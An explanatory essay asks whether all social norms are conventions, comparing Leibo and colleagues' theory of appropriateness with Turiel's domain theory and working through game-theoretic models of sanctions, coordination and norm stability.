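# Are all norms conventions? The theory of appropriateness and the moral–conventional distinction

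## Norms, conventions and the question that divides the two theories

The moral–conventional distinction is the idea that rules of conduct come in two kinds. A child who hits another in the playground and a child who comes to school in pajamas have both broken a rule, and an adult would probably correct both. Many people feel that the two acts are wrong in different ways: hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, while wearing pajamas to school is wrong only because of what people there expect one another to wear. The psychologist Elliot Turiel built a research programme on this difference in the 1970s, and current interest in it goes back to that work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.

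On the opposing view, the two rules are the same sort of thing. Children learn both from the people around them, and both last as long as enough people keep approving and disapproving in the same pattern. A recent theory from Joel Leibo's group at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, points towards this view. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that a community's shared responses are what make behaviour appropriate, both for people and for AI systems. Whether this puts cruelty on a level with bad table manners depends on what "all norms are conventions" means, and it can mean at least four things.

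### The basic terms

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a community shares and backs with approval or disapproval. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of queueing in a café, where anyone who cuts in can expect glares or a sharp word. These are sanctions, which are acts or remarks that convey social approval or disapproval. Sanctions can be negative, from a frown to imprisonment, or positive, such as a smile or a word of praise.

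A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have followed it before, when another pattern could have served. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello". The caller needs some signal that a person is on the line, but any other word would work, and speakers of other languages use different ones.

Keeping to the left of the road in Britain is both a norm and a convention. But friends who always meet at the same spot when they want to have lunch together have a convention and no norm, since a friend who eats elsewhere has done nothing wrong. (William Edmundson reports this example from the philosopher Nicholas Southwood in a 2012 review on the legal site Jotwell.) Everyone agrees that the rule against hitting is a norm, and the dispute is over whether it is also a convention.

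An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other right. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are therefore both equilibria, and nothing in the situation favours one over the other.

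Since the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), many theorists have identified conventions with equilibria of this sort. The idea is attractive because it explains both why conventions are arbitrary, since there are several equilibria, and why they last, since anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. It also explains how a bad convention can last. Politeness, for example, may require long conversations about nothing much, and a person who would happily do without them can't drop them alone without seeming rude.

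Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) do not take this route in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, although readers could easily assume that they do. They object that equilibrium theories require the modeller to assign a number to how much each person values each outcome. Small changes in the ordering of those numbers can change the result, and there is rarely a good basis for choosing them. Their own account relies on the weight of precedent instead of payoffs.

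### Two kinds of artificial learner

Part of the evidence about norms comes from two kinds of computer program, reinforcement learning agents and language models. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. If a designer gives a cleaning robot a point for every object it clears off the floor, the robot will eventually clear floors very well, but it will throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers unless the designer penalises that. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by continuing the text it is given. Human writing already contains the information that phones tend to belong to somebody and candy wrappers don't, so a robot that runs on a language model needs only the instruction to behave as a human janitor would.

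In 2024, Leibo and colleagues used the cleaning robot to show how AI has changed, but the contrast also matters for theories of human norms. A reinforcement learning agent starts with no culture, so any norms that appear among such agents have to grow out of their rewards, whereas a language model starts with the habits of a whole society. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues model people on the language model. In their theory, a person acts by continuing a familiar pattern, in effect by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. They acknowledge that a theory that starts from adults who already have a culture explains less about where culture first came from or how a child acquires it. Domain theorists, the psychologists on the other side, mostly study children.

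### What Turiel set out to refute

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) and Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) both held that moral thinking develops in stages, and that children learn to distinguish rules about harm and fairness from rules about manners and dress only as they get older. They thought that in the earliest stage, children see morality as a set of rules that other people impose, and being good as doing what adults say. Kohlberg thought that from about two and a half to about six, children understand wrong behaviour as, more or less, behaviour that gets punished. If this is right, young children see hitting someone and breaking a rule about pajamas as the same kind of offence.

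Turiel, who was Kohlberg's student, thought that children distinguish morality from convention much earlier than Kohlberg had claimed, because moral and conventional violations give them different experiences. A child who sees someone get hit can see that it hurts without being taught a rule. Larry Nucci, one of Turiel's main collaborators, makes the same point in *Social Domain Theory*, on the website MoralEdK12. Unprovoked hitting affects another person's welfare whatever the rules are, whereas "professor" is a better way to address a college teacher than "Mr." or "Ms." only because people agree that it is. Domain theory, which grew out of this work, holds that morality, convention and personal choice are distinct areas of social knowledge from early childhood.

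To test the idea, Turiel and his colleagues asked children questions such as whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Summarising the findings in *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even where no rule forbids it, and even if adults had given permission. The evidence went heavily against Piaget and Kohlberg on the narrow question of whether young children treat all rules alike. But the early studies used clear cases, such as hitting and stealing on one side and chewing gum in class on the other. A child who can tell these apart may still have no settled way of sorting the many cases in between.

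Turiel did keep one part of his teachers' outlook. Like them, he thought that children work morality out by reflecting on their own dealings with other people. Dahl and Srinivasan describe the shared position as the view that moral ideas are neither built in at birth nor copied from parents. This helps to explain how new generations can reject the values they grew up with, which is awkward for any theory on which children simply absorb what is around them. (Leibo's group has its own explanation of change, in which enough people shift together to set a new precedent.)

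### Four claims

"All norms are conventions" can mean any of the following.

1. People learn norms from other people, and other people's approval and disapproval keep those norms in place.
2. The content of every norm could have been different.
3. The human mind does not treat moral norms as a special kind.
4. No norm has a justification apart from social practice.

Conventionalism is the combination of claims 1, 2 and 3. A conventionalist may go on to accept claim 4, but nothing forces the step.

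Claim 1 is the least controversial. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, point out that children typically acquire the norms of the group they grow up in, whatever their ancestry, and that much of the variation between adults of different societies is already present by the age of nine. Domain theorists accept this for conventions but resist it in part for morality, because on their account a child can gain moral knowledge from watching a playmate cry, and not only from other people's approval.

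The meaning of claim 2 depends on how "could" is read. On a weak reading, one can imagine a community with the opposite norm. Leibo and colleagues accept something close to this when they write in 2024 that almost any collective behaviour could in principle count as appropriate in some culture. On a stronger reading, the opposite norm would have served just as well. That is plausible for "hello" but much less plausible for the ban on killing one's neighbours, since a society without such a ban might not survive for long. Leibo and colleagues grant that every lasting society may need norms that limit harm or promote equality, but they take no stance on whether this is so. They commit themselves only to the view that a large part of appropriateness is arbitrary, so anyone who cites the theory for the stronger reading goes beyond what it claims.

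Arbitrary norms can still be important. For example, a particular word became a slur by historical accident, but that does not make using it any less serious an offence.

Claim 3 is about psychology. Kelly and Stich compare two pictures of how the mind might handle norms. In the first, which Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, a single system identifies the norms of the surrounding community, stores them, and produces the motivation both to comply and to punish people who don't. It stores rules about harming others together with rules about food, sex and burial. In the second, the mind has a moral domain and a conventional domain, each of which gives rise to its own pattern of judgments. Kelly and Stich constructed this second model themselves, because Turiel's school had put little effort into describing the underlying mechanisms. The first picture amounts to claim 3, which the second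 denies. Sripada and Stich hold that the single system is innate and that only its contents vary, so the dispute is not between nature and nurture.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) lean towards claim 3. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they assume that people generally have trouble telling important rules from "silly" ones, because breaking either kind brings the same social punishment. They add in a footnote that cross-cultural evidence has already rebutted Turiel's account, citing a review by Edouard Machery and Stich. But their assumption about silly rules is weaker than claim 3, because people could be bad at telling which rules their society depends on and still sort rules confidently into moral and conventional, even if they made many mistakes.

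Claim 4 concerns justification. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Southwood 2011) proposes that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds. A conventional judgment rests at least partly on the fact that "we do things this way here", and a moral judgment does not. Edmundson's Jotwell review gives the example of a decanter of port. At some tables, passing it to the right breaks a hallowed custom, but few people would call that morally wrong, whereas they would call rape wrong however common it was. According to claim 4, the rule against rape ultimately has no more justification than the rule about the port. Moral relativism develops this idea. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, on LibreTexts, David Velleman explains that the relativist compares "wrong" to "tall". The same man can count as tall among the Mbuti and short among the Kikuyu. Whether he is tall has no answer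 without some such comparison group, and the relativist says the same about whether an act is wrong.

Claim 1 doesn't entail the other claims, although people often infer them from it. When C. S. Lewis gave radio talks on morality during the Second World War, some listeners wrote in to suggest that the moral law was just a social convention, since we learn it through education. Lewis (1952) replied in *Mere Christianity* that we also learn the multiplication table at school, and that a child who grew up alone on a desert island wouldn't know it. Teachers also enforce the table, so claim 1 is true of the rule that seven times eight is 56. Claim 2 is false of this rule because, although people might have used different numerals, no school could have made the answer 54. The counterpart of claim 3 is also false if pupils treat arithmetic as a special kind of rule, thinking that the head teacher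 could abolish the school uniform but could not change the product. Claim 4 is false because anyone can justify the rule by counting seven rows of eight objects, without appealing to what schools do.

Lewis went on to argue that morality is like mathematics rather than the rule of the road. That claim is much more contentious, and the example doesn't depend on it. A child may learn from her parents' scolding that hitting is wrong, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is a convention, like a dress code, or holds independently of convention, like the multiplication table.

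Either of claims 3 and 4 could also be true without the other. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished the question of whether a judgment is moral, rather than, say, legal or aesthetic, from the question of whether it is correct. Turiel's experiments address the first question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domain theorists, including Nucci, have sometimes written as though evidence that a judgment is moral also established that it is true. It does not, because people might be under an illusion when they sort norms into two kinds. Southwood himself leaves open the possibility that moral judgments are really conventional judgments that we mistakenly project beyond our practices. Conversely, the mind might process every norm through one system even if cruelty is wrong for reasons unrelated to what any community approves.

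## Formal models in which sanctions can hold almost any rule in place

Much of the support for claim 2, that every norm could have had different content, comes from game-theoretic models in which a group could settle into many equilibria, each with its own rule.

### Lewis on coordination

In *Convention*, David Lewis describes a problem with the telephones in Oberlin, Ohio, his home town. Local calls used to go dead without warning after three minutes. If both people then rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. In the table below, each person gets 1 if the call resumes and 0 if it doesn't. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell and Bob's second.

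| | Bob calls back | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Like the two drivers on the narrow road, Ann and Bob have two equally good equilibria. Either Ann calls and Bob waits, or Bob calls and Ann waits. Oberlin's residents settled on a rule that the original caller calls back. Lewis points out that they could almost as easily have settled on the person who received the call, the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet.

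In what Lewis calls a coordination problem, people's interests largely coincide, but there are at least two good ways to fit their actions together. He first roughly defines a convention as a regularity in how people deal with a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A convention may start by luck or explicit agreement. After that, people do what worked last time because they expect everyone else to do the same.

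Sanctions add very little in such cases. American police will stop a driver who keeps to the left, but Lewis observes that drivers would keep right even without the police, and that if everyone else kept left, they would too, whether or not there were police.

### Rules that people want to break

Rules against stealing and cheating are different, because a person can gain by breaking them while everyone else complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which two academics swap houses for their sabbaticals. Each wants to come home to a clean house, and each would find it easier to leave the other's in a mess. With some plausible numbers, the payoffs look like this:

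| | Bob cleans | Bob leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cleans** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann leaves a mess** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gains 1 by leaving a mess, whatever Bob does, and the same goes for Bob. Two messy houses are therefore the only equilibrium, although both academics would prefer two clean ones. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis's account doesn't cover a rule of cleaning up here, because both of them cleaning isn't an equilibrium.

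Lewis also requires of a convention that nobody would be better off if someone else broke it. Suppose that people in a social circle all dress alike, but many of them would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Their shared style is an equilibrium, but Lewis denies that it is a convention.

If Ann and Bob swap houses every summer, each can respond to a mess by leaving one the following year, which may make cleaning worth the trouble. Sugden loosens Lewis's definition of convention to include arrangements like this. But they rely on the same two people meeting again. Many norms govern how people treat strangers, and in those cases a third party usually has to impose the penalty.

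### A game with sanctions

In a hypothetical group of ten people, anyone who breaks a certain rule gains 3. Each of the other nine then imposes a sanction. The rule-breaker loses 1 from each sanction, and the person imposing it loses 0.2 in time and awkwardness. Anyone who lets the offence pass loses 0.5 because the rest of the group thinks less of them.

Suppose that everyone else complies and sanctions. A person who breaks the rule ends up with 3 − 9 = −6, compared with 0 for complying. A person who sees someone else break it loses 0.2 by sanctioning and 0.5 by doing nothing, so sanctioning is better by 0.3. Nobody gains by being the only one to change either habit, so compliance and sanctioning are both stable. While everyone complies, nobody has to sanction, so nobody loses the 0.2. Four sanctioners are enough to make breaking the rule worse than complying.

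Living without the rule would be just as stable for the same ten people. If nobody sanctions, and nobody thinks less of people who don't sanction, a lone sanctioner would lose 0.2 and deter no one.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the content of the rule. The table below applies it to three rules and adds more invented numbers for the effects on other people. A theft reduces the victim's payoff by 5, and foot-binding reduces a daughter's by 10. Each family has one daughter. Without a rule, everyone would steal once and be stolen from once, everyone would wear a red hat, and no parent would bind a daughter's feet.

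| Rule | What the 3 stands for | Payoff to a lone rule-breaker | Effect of the rule on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not steal | The value of the goods to the thief | −6 | +20 |
| Do not wear a red hat | The pleasure of wearing one | −6 | −30 |
| Bind your daughter's feet | A parent's relief at sparing her | −6 | −130 |

The ban on theft spares each person a net loss of 2. The hat rule deprives each person of a pleasure worth 3, and the foot-binding rule leaves each family worse off by 13. But a parent who is the only one to defy the foot-binding rule faces the same −6 as a thief. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) also finds, in a model of how norms evolve, that norms can be stable even when they lower both individual and group payoffs.

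### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

The game assumes the loss of 0.5. Without it, a person who sanctions gives up 0.2 and gains nothing, so each person does better to leave sanctioning to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a public goods problem. Punishing cheats benefits everyone, so people who cooperate but never punish share the benefit without giving anything up for it. Punishing the non-punishers only moves the problem up a level, because someone has to give something up to do that too.

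*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents an influential model of people who interact repeatedly in groups. They choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to cooperate and whether to punish others, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time. Boyd and Richerson found two ways punishment could sustain cooperation.

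The first requires that a person gain more from cooperation than they lose by coercing everyone else. Punishers can then survive alongside people who cooperate only after being punished and, sometimes, people who cooperate but never punish. According to Henrich and Boyd, punishment may spread at first under these conditions but never becomes more than modestly common.

The other way relies on what Boyd and Richerson call moralistic strategies. A moralist cooperates, punishes those who don't, and also punishes those who fail to punish. If punishment hurts enough, a population of moralists is stable. Someone who cooperates but doesn't punish loses more by being punished than they save by not punishing. A figure like the 0.5 can arise this way, because the same people punish both the original offence and the failure to punish it.

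In this second result, moralists could enforce any act that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group, which explains the "anything else" in the title. Leibo and colleagues, whose own theory does not use payoffs, cite the result in 2024 when they acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour.

However, the result applies to moralists who are already common. With the numbers above, a single moralist among nine rule-breakers would lose 1.8 by punishing them all and deter none. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others do the same, so a small minority doesn't waste its effort. Henrich and Boyd add a slight tendency to copy the majority. When most people punish, occasions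 to punish a non-punisher are rare, so shirking saves very little, and even weak conformity can outweigh that saving.

These models don't show whether real communities work this way. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but argues that ethnographic evidence on punishment without central authority doesn't support the broader claims drawn from those experiments. The criticism probably matters less for frowns and gossip, which burden the punisher very little, but these sanctions must still hurt enough to outweigh what people gain by breaking the rule.

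### Agreeing on what counts as an offence

The models so far assume that everyone recognises an offence on sight. That is reasonable for red hats, but less so for theft, because people may disagree about whether something was stolen or borrowed. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model this problem in *What is Law?*. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can sometimes save money by delivering something other than what a buyer expected. No court or police force can impose a penalty, so the buyers can only refuse to buy for a while.

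Suppose the price is 10 and proper delivery costs the seller 6, so each sale earns 4. The seller values next period's profit at 90 per cent of today's, so a sale next period is worth 3.6. Cheating one buyer saves 6. If only that buyer stays away next time, the seller loses 3.6 and still gains 2.4 by cheating. If the other buyer stays away too, the seller loses 7.2, which is more than cheating saves. The boycott therefore deters cheating only if the buyer who wasn't cheated joins in.

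That buyer may not know whether the seller did anything wrong. The packaging may have been unsuitable or the goods late, and each buyer judges such things by private standards that the other can't reconstruct. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers need a "common logic", a publicly known scheme that sorts every act into wrongful or not wrongful. Village elders, a merchants' guild, a body of religious teaching or a supreme court could supply one.

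The second buyer also needs a reason to forgo a useful purchase, which a shared classification doesn't provide. In the model, the buyer joins the boycott to show everyone else that they still think the arrangement is worth having. If either buyer fails to take part, the others conclude that the arrangement is over, and the seller is free to cheat again.

This limits the scheme, because a buyer whose complaints it never recognised would have no reason to keep it going. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the classification must be general and impersonal enough for each enforcer to expect some benefit, and open to new kinds of complaint. It must also be stable, since otherwise punishing under today's rules would reveal nothing about tomorrow's. So the model leaves less room for arbitrary content than Boyd and Richerson's. Many details are still arbitrary, such as how late a delivery can be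 before it counts as wrongful. The scheme also has to serve only the people whose help it needs, so it could ignore the interests of slaves or children if nobody relied on them to enforce it.

### Bicchieri's conditional norms

One could accept everything so far about how norms work and still deny that moral rules are norms of this kind. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri takes roughly this position, since she distinguishes social norms from moral rules. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno counts Bicchieri's theory among the most sophisticated of those that explain norms through rational choice and equilibrium.

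The line depends on which expectations people need before they are willing to comply. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri thinks that people prefer to follow norms on condition that they have certain expectations. Empirical expectations are about what others will do, and they are enough for driving on the right. A social norm also requires normative expectations, which are about what others think one ought to do. Suppose Ann expects most people who swap houses to clean up and to think that she should too. If she then prefers to clean, the norm has turned something like a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like the telephone problem. If she stops expecting others to clean, she goes back to leaving a mess.

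Unlike a social norm, a moral rule applies whatever others do, at least in principle. Someone who stops queueing when the queue breaks down was following a social norm. A person is following a moral rule if they would refuse to torture a prisoner even if all their colleagues did it and thought them a fool for refusing.

Nobody in the sanctioning game follows the rule unconditionally, because they respond only to payoffs and would break it as soon as the sanctions stopped. Bicchieri's distinction therefore shows that someone can accept an equilibrium theory of social norms without accepting conventionalism. But it doesn't establish domain theory, because it separates motives rather than subject matter. One person may refrain from theft unconditionally and another only because the neighbours would disapprove. A devout person may also keep a dietary rule unconditionally, though the rule protects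 nobody from harm. Unconditional commitment can also come from upbringing, so the distinction is compatible with claim 1.

Lahno also doubts, more generally, that a pure rational-choice theory can fully explain why norms motivate people or what makes them normative. The sanctioning game treats a neighbour's reproach and a mugger's threat simply as losses. Such a model can't settle claim 3, that the mind has no special category for moral norms, because it leaves out how people think about the rules they follow.

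### Stability and selection

In these models almost any rule could be stable, but the models don't show that all stable rules are equally likely to arise, spread and survive. They therefore don't establish that it is arbitrary which rules a society has.

Suppose a population can coordinate on practice A or practice B. Two people who meet get 2 each if both follow A, 1 each if both follow B, and nothing if they differ. Either practice is stable once everyone follows it. If a share *x* of the population follows A, then people who follow A get 2*x* on average and people who follow B get 1 − *x*, so A does better whenever *x* is above one third. If people gradually switch to whichever practice gives them more, and every starting share is equally likely, the population ends up with A two times out of three. It would end up with A more often if two people following A got more than 2 each.

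For this reason, some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cailin O'Connor's proposal to measure it by how likely the different outcomes were to emerge. O'Connor concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. On such a scale, the Oberlin telephone rule would be highly arbitrary and a ban on theft much less so.

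A ban on theft is also easier to start than a ban on red hats. Someone whose goat has just been stolen is angry and has a reason to retaliate before any rule exists. Few people have a comparable reason to punish someone for wearing a red hat, so a hat rule needs something else to motivate its first few enforcers.

A rule's survival also depends on how much people gain by breaking it. The game set that gain at 3 for each rule, but sparing a daughter years of pain is probably worth more to a parent than wearing a red hat. If it were worth 8, eight sanctioners would only cancel the gain, and all nine would have to punish defiance to make it a loss. The rule could then fail if one sympathetic neighbour refused to take part, while the hat rule could lose five of its nine enforcers and still hold. Harmful rules should therefore be more fragile, other things being equal, but they can still last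 if the sanctions are harsh or if those who suffer most have no say in whether to comply.

Competition between groups can favour useful rules even when every rule is stable within its own group. Suppose half of a large number of villages have a ban on theft. If the villages with the ban grow 3 per cent faster per generation, their people will outnumber the others by more than four to one after 50 generations. Villages may also copy a prosperous neighbour's rules, or lose people to it. Henrich and Boyd propose a process of this kind, in which cooperation becomes stable in one group and then spreads to others. Because sanctions can stabilise almost any rule within a group, they help this process by keeping villages different from one another for long enough that better rules might spread.

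Selection can also act on what people care about. In *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, Alger and Weibull (2015) study populations in which people interact with others who share their preferences somewhat more often than they would by chance. They find that pure selfishness is then evolutionarily unstable, and that one kind of moral preference is stable. People with this preference give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do, and that weight matches the strength of the tendency to interact with people who share their preferences.

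None of these processes selects for preventing harm as such. Competition between villages favours whatever rules help a village outlast its rivals, which could include both a ban on stealing from neighbours and a duty to raid the next valley. This competition can also be slow, so a harmful rule may persist for centuries before a rival displaces it.

If rules against killing and theft turn out to be nearly universal, that is evidence against the stronger reading of claim 2, that the opposite rules would have served just as well. It isn't evidence against claim 3, because groups without a ban on killing might have died out even if the surviving groups learned and enforced their ban in exactly the same way as a rule about hats.

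## The theory of appropriateness of Leibo and colleagues

The ten people in the sanctioning game know which rule applies and what happens to anyone who breaks it. Real people often have to work this out on the spot. Someone who walks into a funeral, a cinema or a job interview usually does roughly what others there expect, without much thought and without anyone explaining the rules. Leibo's group wants to explain how people manage this.

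The group has developed its theory over several papers. *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an online index to the series, describes the 2024 paper as the full treatment, at more than 100 pages, and the 2026 paper as one of two that concentrate on human behaviour.

### Five facts to explain

Leibo and colleagues start from five regularities that they think any account of appropriateness has to cover.

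Appropriateness depends on context and on people's roles. Talking loudly is fine in a park but rude in a cinema. A man can joke about his own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too heartily will probably give offence.

Much of what counts as appropriate is arbitrary, but people still care about it. In Russia, religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

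Acting appropriately is usually automatic. Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a traveller named Martha spends the night in a friend's spare room. She takes a mediocre book of short stories to bed and, without a thought, passes over her friend's diaries, which would interest her far more. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge.

Norms can change quickly. Mask-wearing spread fast during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Damon Centola and colleagues found in an experiment that a whole group would switch conventions once about 25 per cent of its members stuck to a different one. Other norms stay the same for decades or longer.

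Finally, people enforce appropriateness with sanctions from an early age. Two- and three-year-olds object when someone breaks a rule they have seen in action only once. Six-year-olds will give something up to punish selfishness between two children they don't know. Many sanctions never reach their target. People who tell their friends that the president behaved disgracefully are unlikely to change the president's behavior, but they affect what their friends expect of presidents.

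Not all of these facts can count as evidence for the theory. Sanctioning follows from the theory's definition of a norm, as Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge. They set out to explain arbitrariness, so if they succeed, they will have shown how a norm can be arbitrary, but not how many norms are arbitrary.

### Acting by completing a pattern

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen suggested that people decide what to do as if they were answering three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? Leibo and colleagues model this computationally by giving each simulated person something like a language model for a brain.

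The model has a memory of past events and a network, *p*, which has learned to predict what comes next in a sequence. It also has a "global workspace", which holds the information currently in use, such as what the person sees and any memories that seem relevant. The network continues the sequence in the workspace, and the person does whatever the continuation describes. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion.

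Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table and recalls that she is hungry and likes apples. If the question in the workspace is what Alice does next, the network will probably output that she eats the apple, so she eats it. Her action *a* is a random draw from the probabilities *p*(*a* | *o*, *z*), where *o* is what she observes and *z* is everything else in the workspace.

If Alice also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also come up in many other situations involving apples. In their 2026 version of the example, Leibo and colleagues replace the banana with a plate. Alice doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network's training already makes it very unlikely that she will eat one. A friend's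 request, a taboo and the fact that plates are inedible therefore all affect her through the same mechanism.

Leibo and colleagues use the three questions to describe how a person organises information, and don't claim that people recite them to themselves. People can learn other ways of organising it, such as listing the options, working out the consequences of each and choosing the best. In the 2026 paper, this procedure is itself a norm, which some communities teach and enforce. For example, journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

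They contrast this with bow-making among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. Expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those interviewed defended their choices by saying, for example, that this was the Hadza way. Yet the Hadza get most of their meat with these bows. The example supports claim 1, that people learn norms from one another. It also shows why claim 1 doesn't imply the strong reading of claim 2, since a bow made to a different tradition might not have killed anything.

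### From precedent to norms

Leibo and colleagues take their definition of a convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A pattern of behaviour is a convention if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, as they do when they decorate for Christmas in red and green. Reproduction is looser than copying and requires only that if the original had been different in some respect, the later version would have differed in that respect too. A manufacturer who makes nuts to fit existing bolts is reproducing a pattern, although a nut looks nothing like a bolt. The reference to precedent excludes patterns that people pass on because they work better than the alternatives, such as a good way of joining wood.

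In 2024, Leibo and colleagues turned this definition into a thought experiment. Suppose someone edited all of a person's memories of greetings so that everyone in them, including the person, said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello". A convention-sensitive person would then greet people with "duck duck duck".

Let *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) be the probability that a person with memories *m* responds to observation *o* with action *a*. Here *o* is meeting someone, *a* is "hello" and *a*′ is "duck duck duck". The edited memories are *m*′. The edit has to make "hello" less likely than it was before:

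*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*)

It also has to leave "hello" less likely than "duck duck duck":

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < *p*(*a*′ | *o*, *m*′)

The edit must cover "hi" and other equivalents as well, or those precedents would survive. Leibo and colleagues treat two expressions as similar in meaning if swapping one for the other barely changes what the network predicts next. Formally, if *c* is the original context and *c*′ is the same context after the swap, they require

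D[*p*(· | *c*) ‖ *p*(· | *c*′)] < ε

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ε is a small threshold.

A fuller definition deals with one context at a time, so editing memories of phone calls changes how the person answers the phone. It also allows editing only a share *f* of the relevant memories, and requires "duck duck duck" to become more likely as *f* rises. The numbers below are invented but satisfy all of these conditions.

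| Share of memories edited (*f*) | Probability of "hello" | Probability of "duck duck duck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The same set-up gives a measure of how firmly precedent holds a convention in place. The measure uses a chosen rate *r*, say 0.7. The person must currently say "hello" with a probability above *r*, and there must be some share *f* at which "duck duck duck" passes *r* instead. Leibo and colleagues call the smallest such share the counterfactual weight of precedent. In the table, it lies between a half and three quarters.

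Leibo and colleagues calculate the probability that a group follows a shared pattern by multiplying the probabilities that each member plays their part. If that probability is 0.99 for each of ten people, all ten play their part about 90 per cent of the time; if it is 0.9, only about 35 per cent. One person can therefore disrupt a shared pattern, for example by stepping onto the tracks of the London Underground, but it takes many people acting together to establish a new one.

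Precedent alone can't stop people from doing something they would otherwise prefer, which is why the theory also needs sanctions. Suppose a person remembers a colleague answering the phone with "What?", and someone adds to that memory the detail that the boss winced. If *a* is now answering with "What?" and *m*″ is the memory with the wince added, the person is sanction-sensitive if

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*″) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*)

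For approval, the inequality is reversed. The person only has to hear about the sanction, and doesn't have to be its target or even present when it happens.

Leibo and colleagues call choosing *a* over *a*′ in a given context normative when at least one conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages *a* or discourages *a*′, and that pattern extends across much of a society, including people who don't know each other. A family that expects everyone to wash their hands on coming home has a convention, but they don't call it a norm because its scope is too narrow.

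### Where the definition leaves the rule against hitting

By these definitions, some norms are not conventions. Leibo and colleagues give the example of skilled woodworking. Other people encourage it, so it is normative, but woodworkers also use its techniques because the joints hold. Only the pattern of approval and disapproval has to be conventional, not the behaviour itself.

Similarly, people might refrain from hitting mainly because it hurts, while their disapproval of people who hit is conventional. But a domain theorist would say that people also disapprove of hitting because it hurts, and would do so even if others stopped disapproving. If that is right, precedent is not the main reason for the disapproval, and the rule against hitting is not a norm in the theory's technical sense, although almost every community enforces it. The definition can't settle this disagreement, because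 it applies to hitting only if the domain theorist is wrong about why people disapprove.

The memory-editing test raises the same question. In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues call a person convention-sensitive only if the edit works for any response to any observation, and probably nobody meets that standard. Someone whose memories all showed people picking up hot coals might pick one up once, but the burn would soon outweigh the precedents. Leibo and colleagues allow for such influences, which don't come from other people's approval. So it makes more sense to apply the test to one behaviour at a time, and to ask whether hitting is more like saying "hello" or picking up a coal.

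Domain theorists hold that a victim cries regardless of what anyone else has done before. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the cry is itself a sanction, since they define a sanction very broadly, as any socially caused information that makes a person favour a different action (2026). But they also hold that people learn from their surroundings which signals convey disapproval, and it is hard to believe that a toddler's scream of pain depends on convention in that way.

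### Two conjectures

Leibo and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that populations keep their established norms and that newcomers adopt the norms they find. They reason that each sanction pushes people towards compliance and adds to the precedent for sanctioning. A newcomer sees others being sanctioned, adjusts, and eventually joins in the sanctioning.

The newcomer has to recognise a sanction when one occurs. Leibo and colleagues tell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She repeatedly missed their warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

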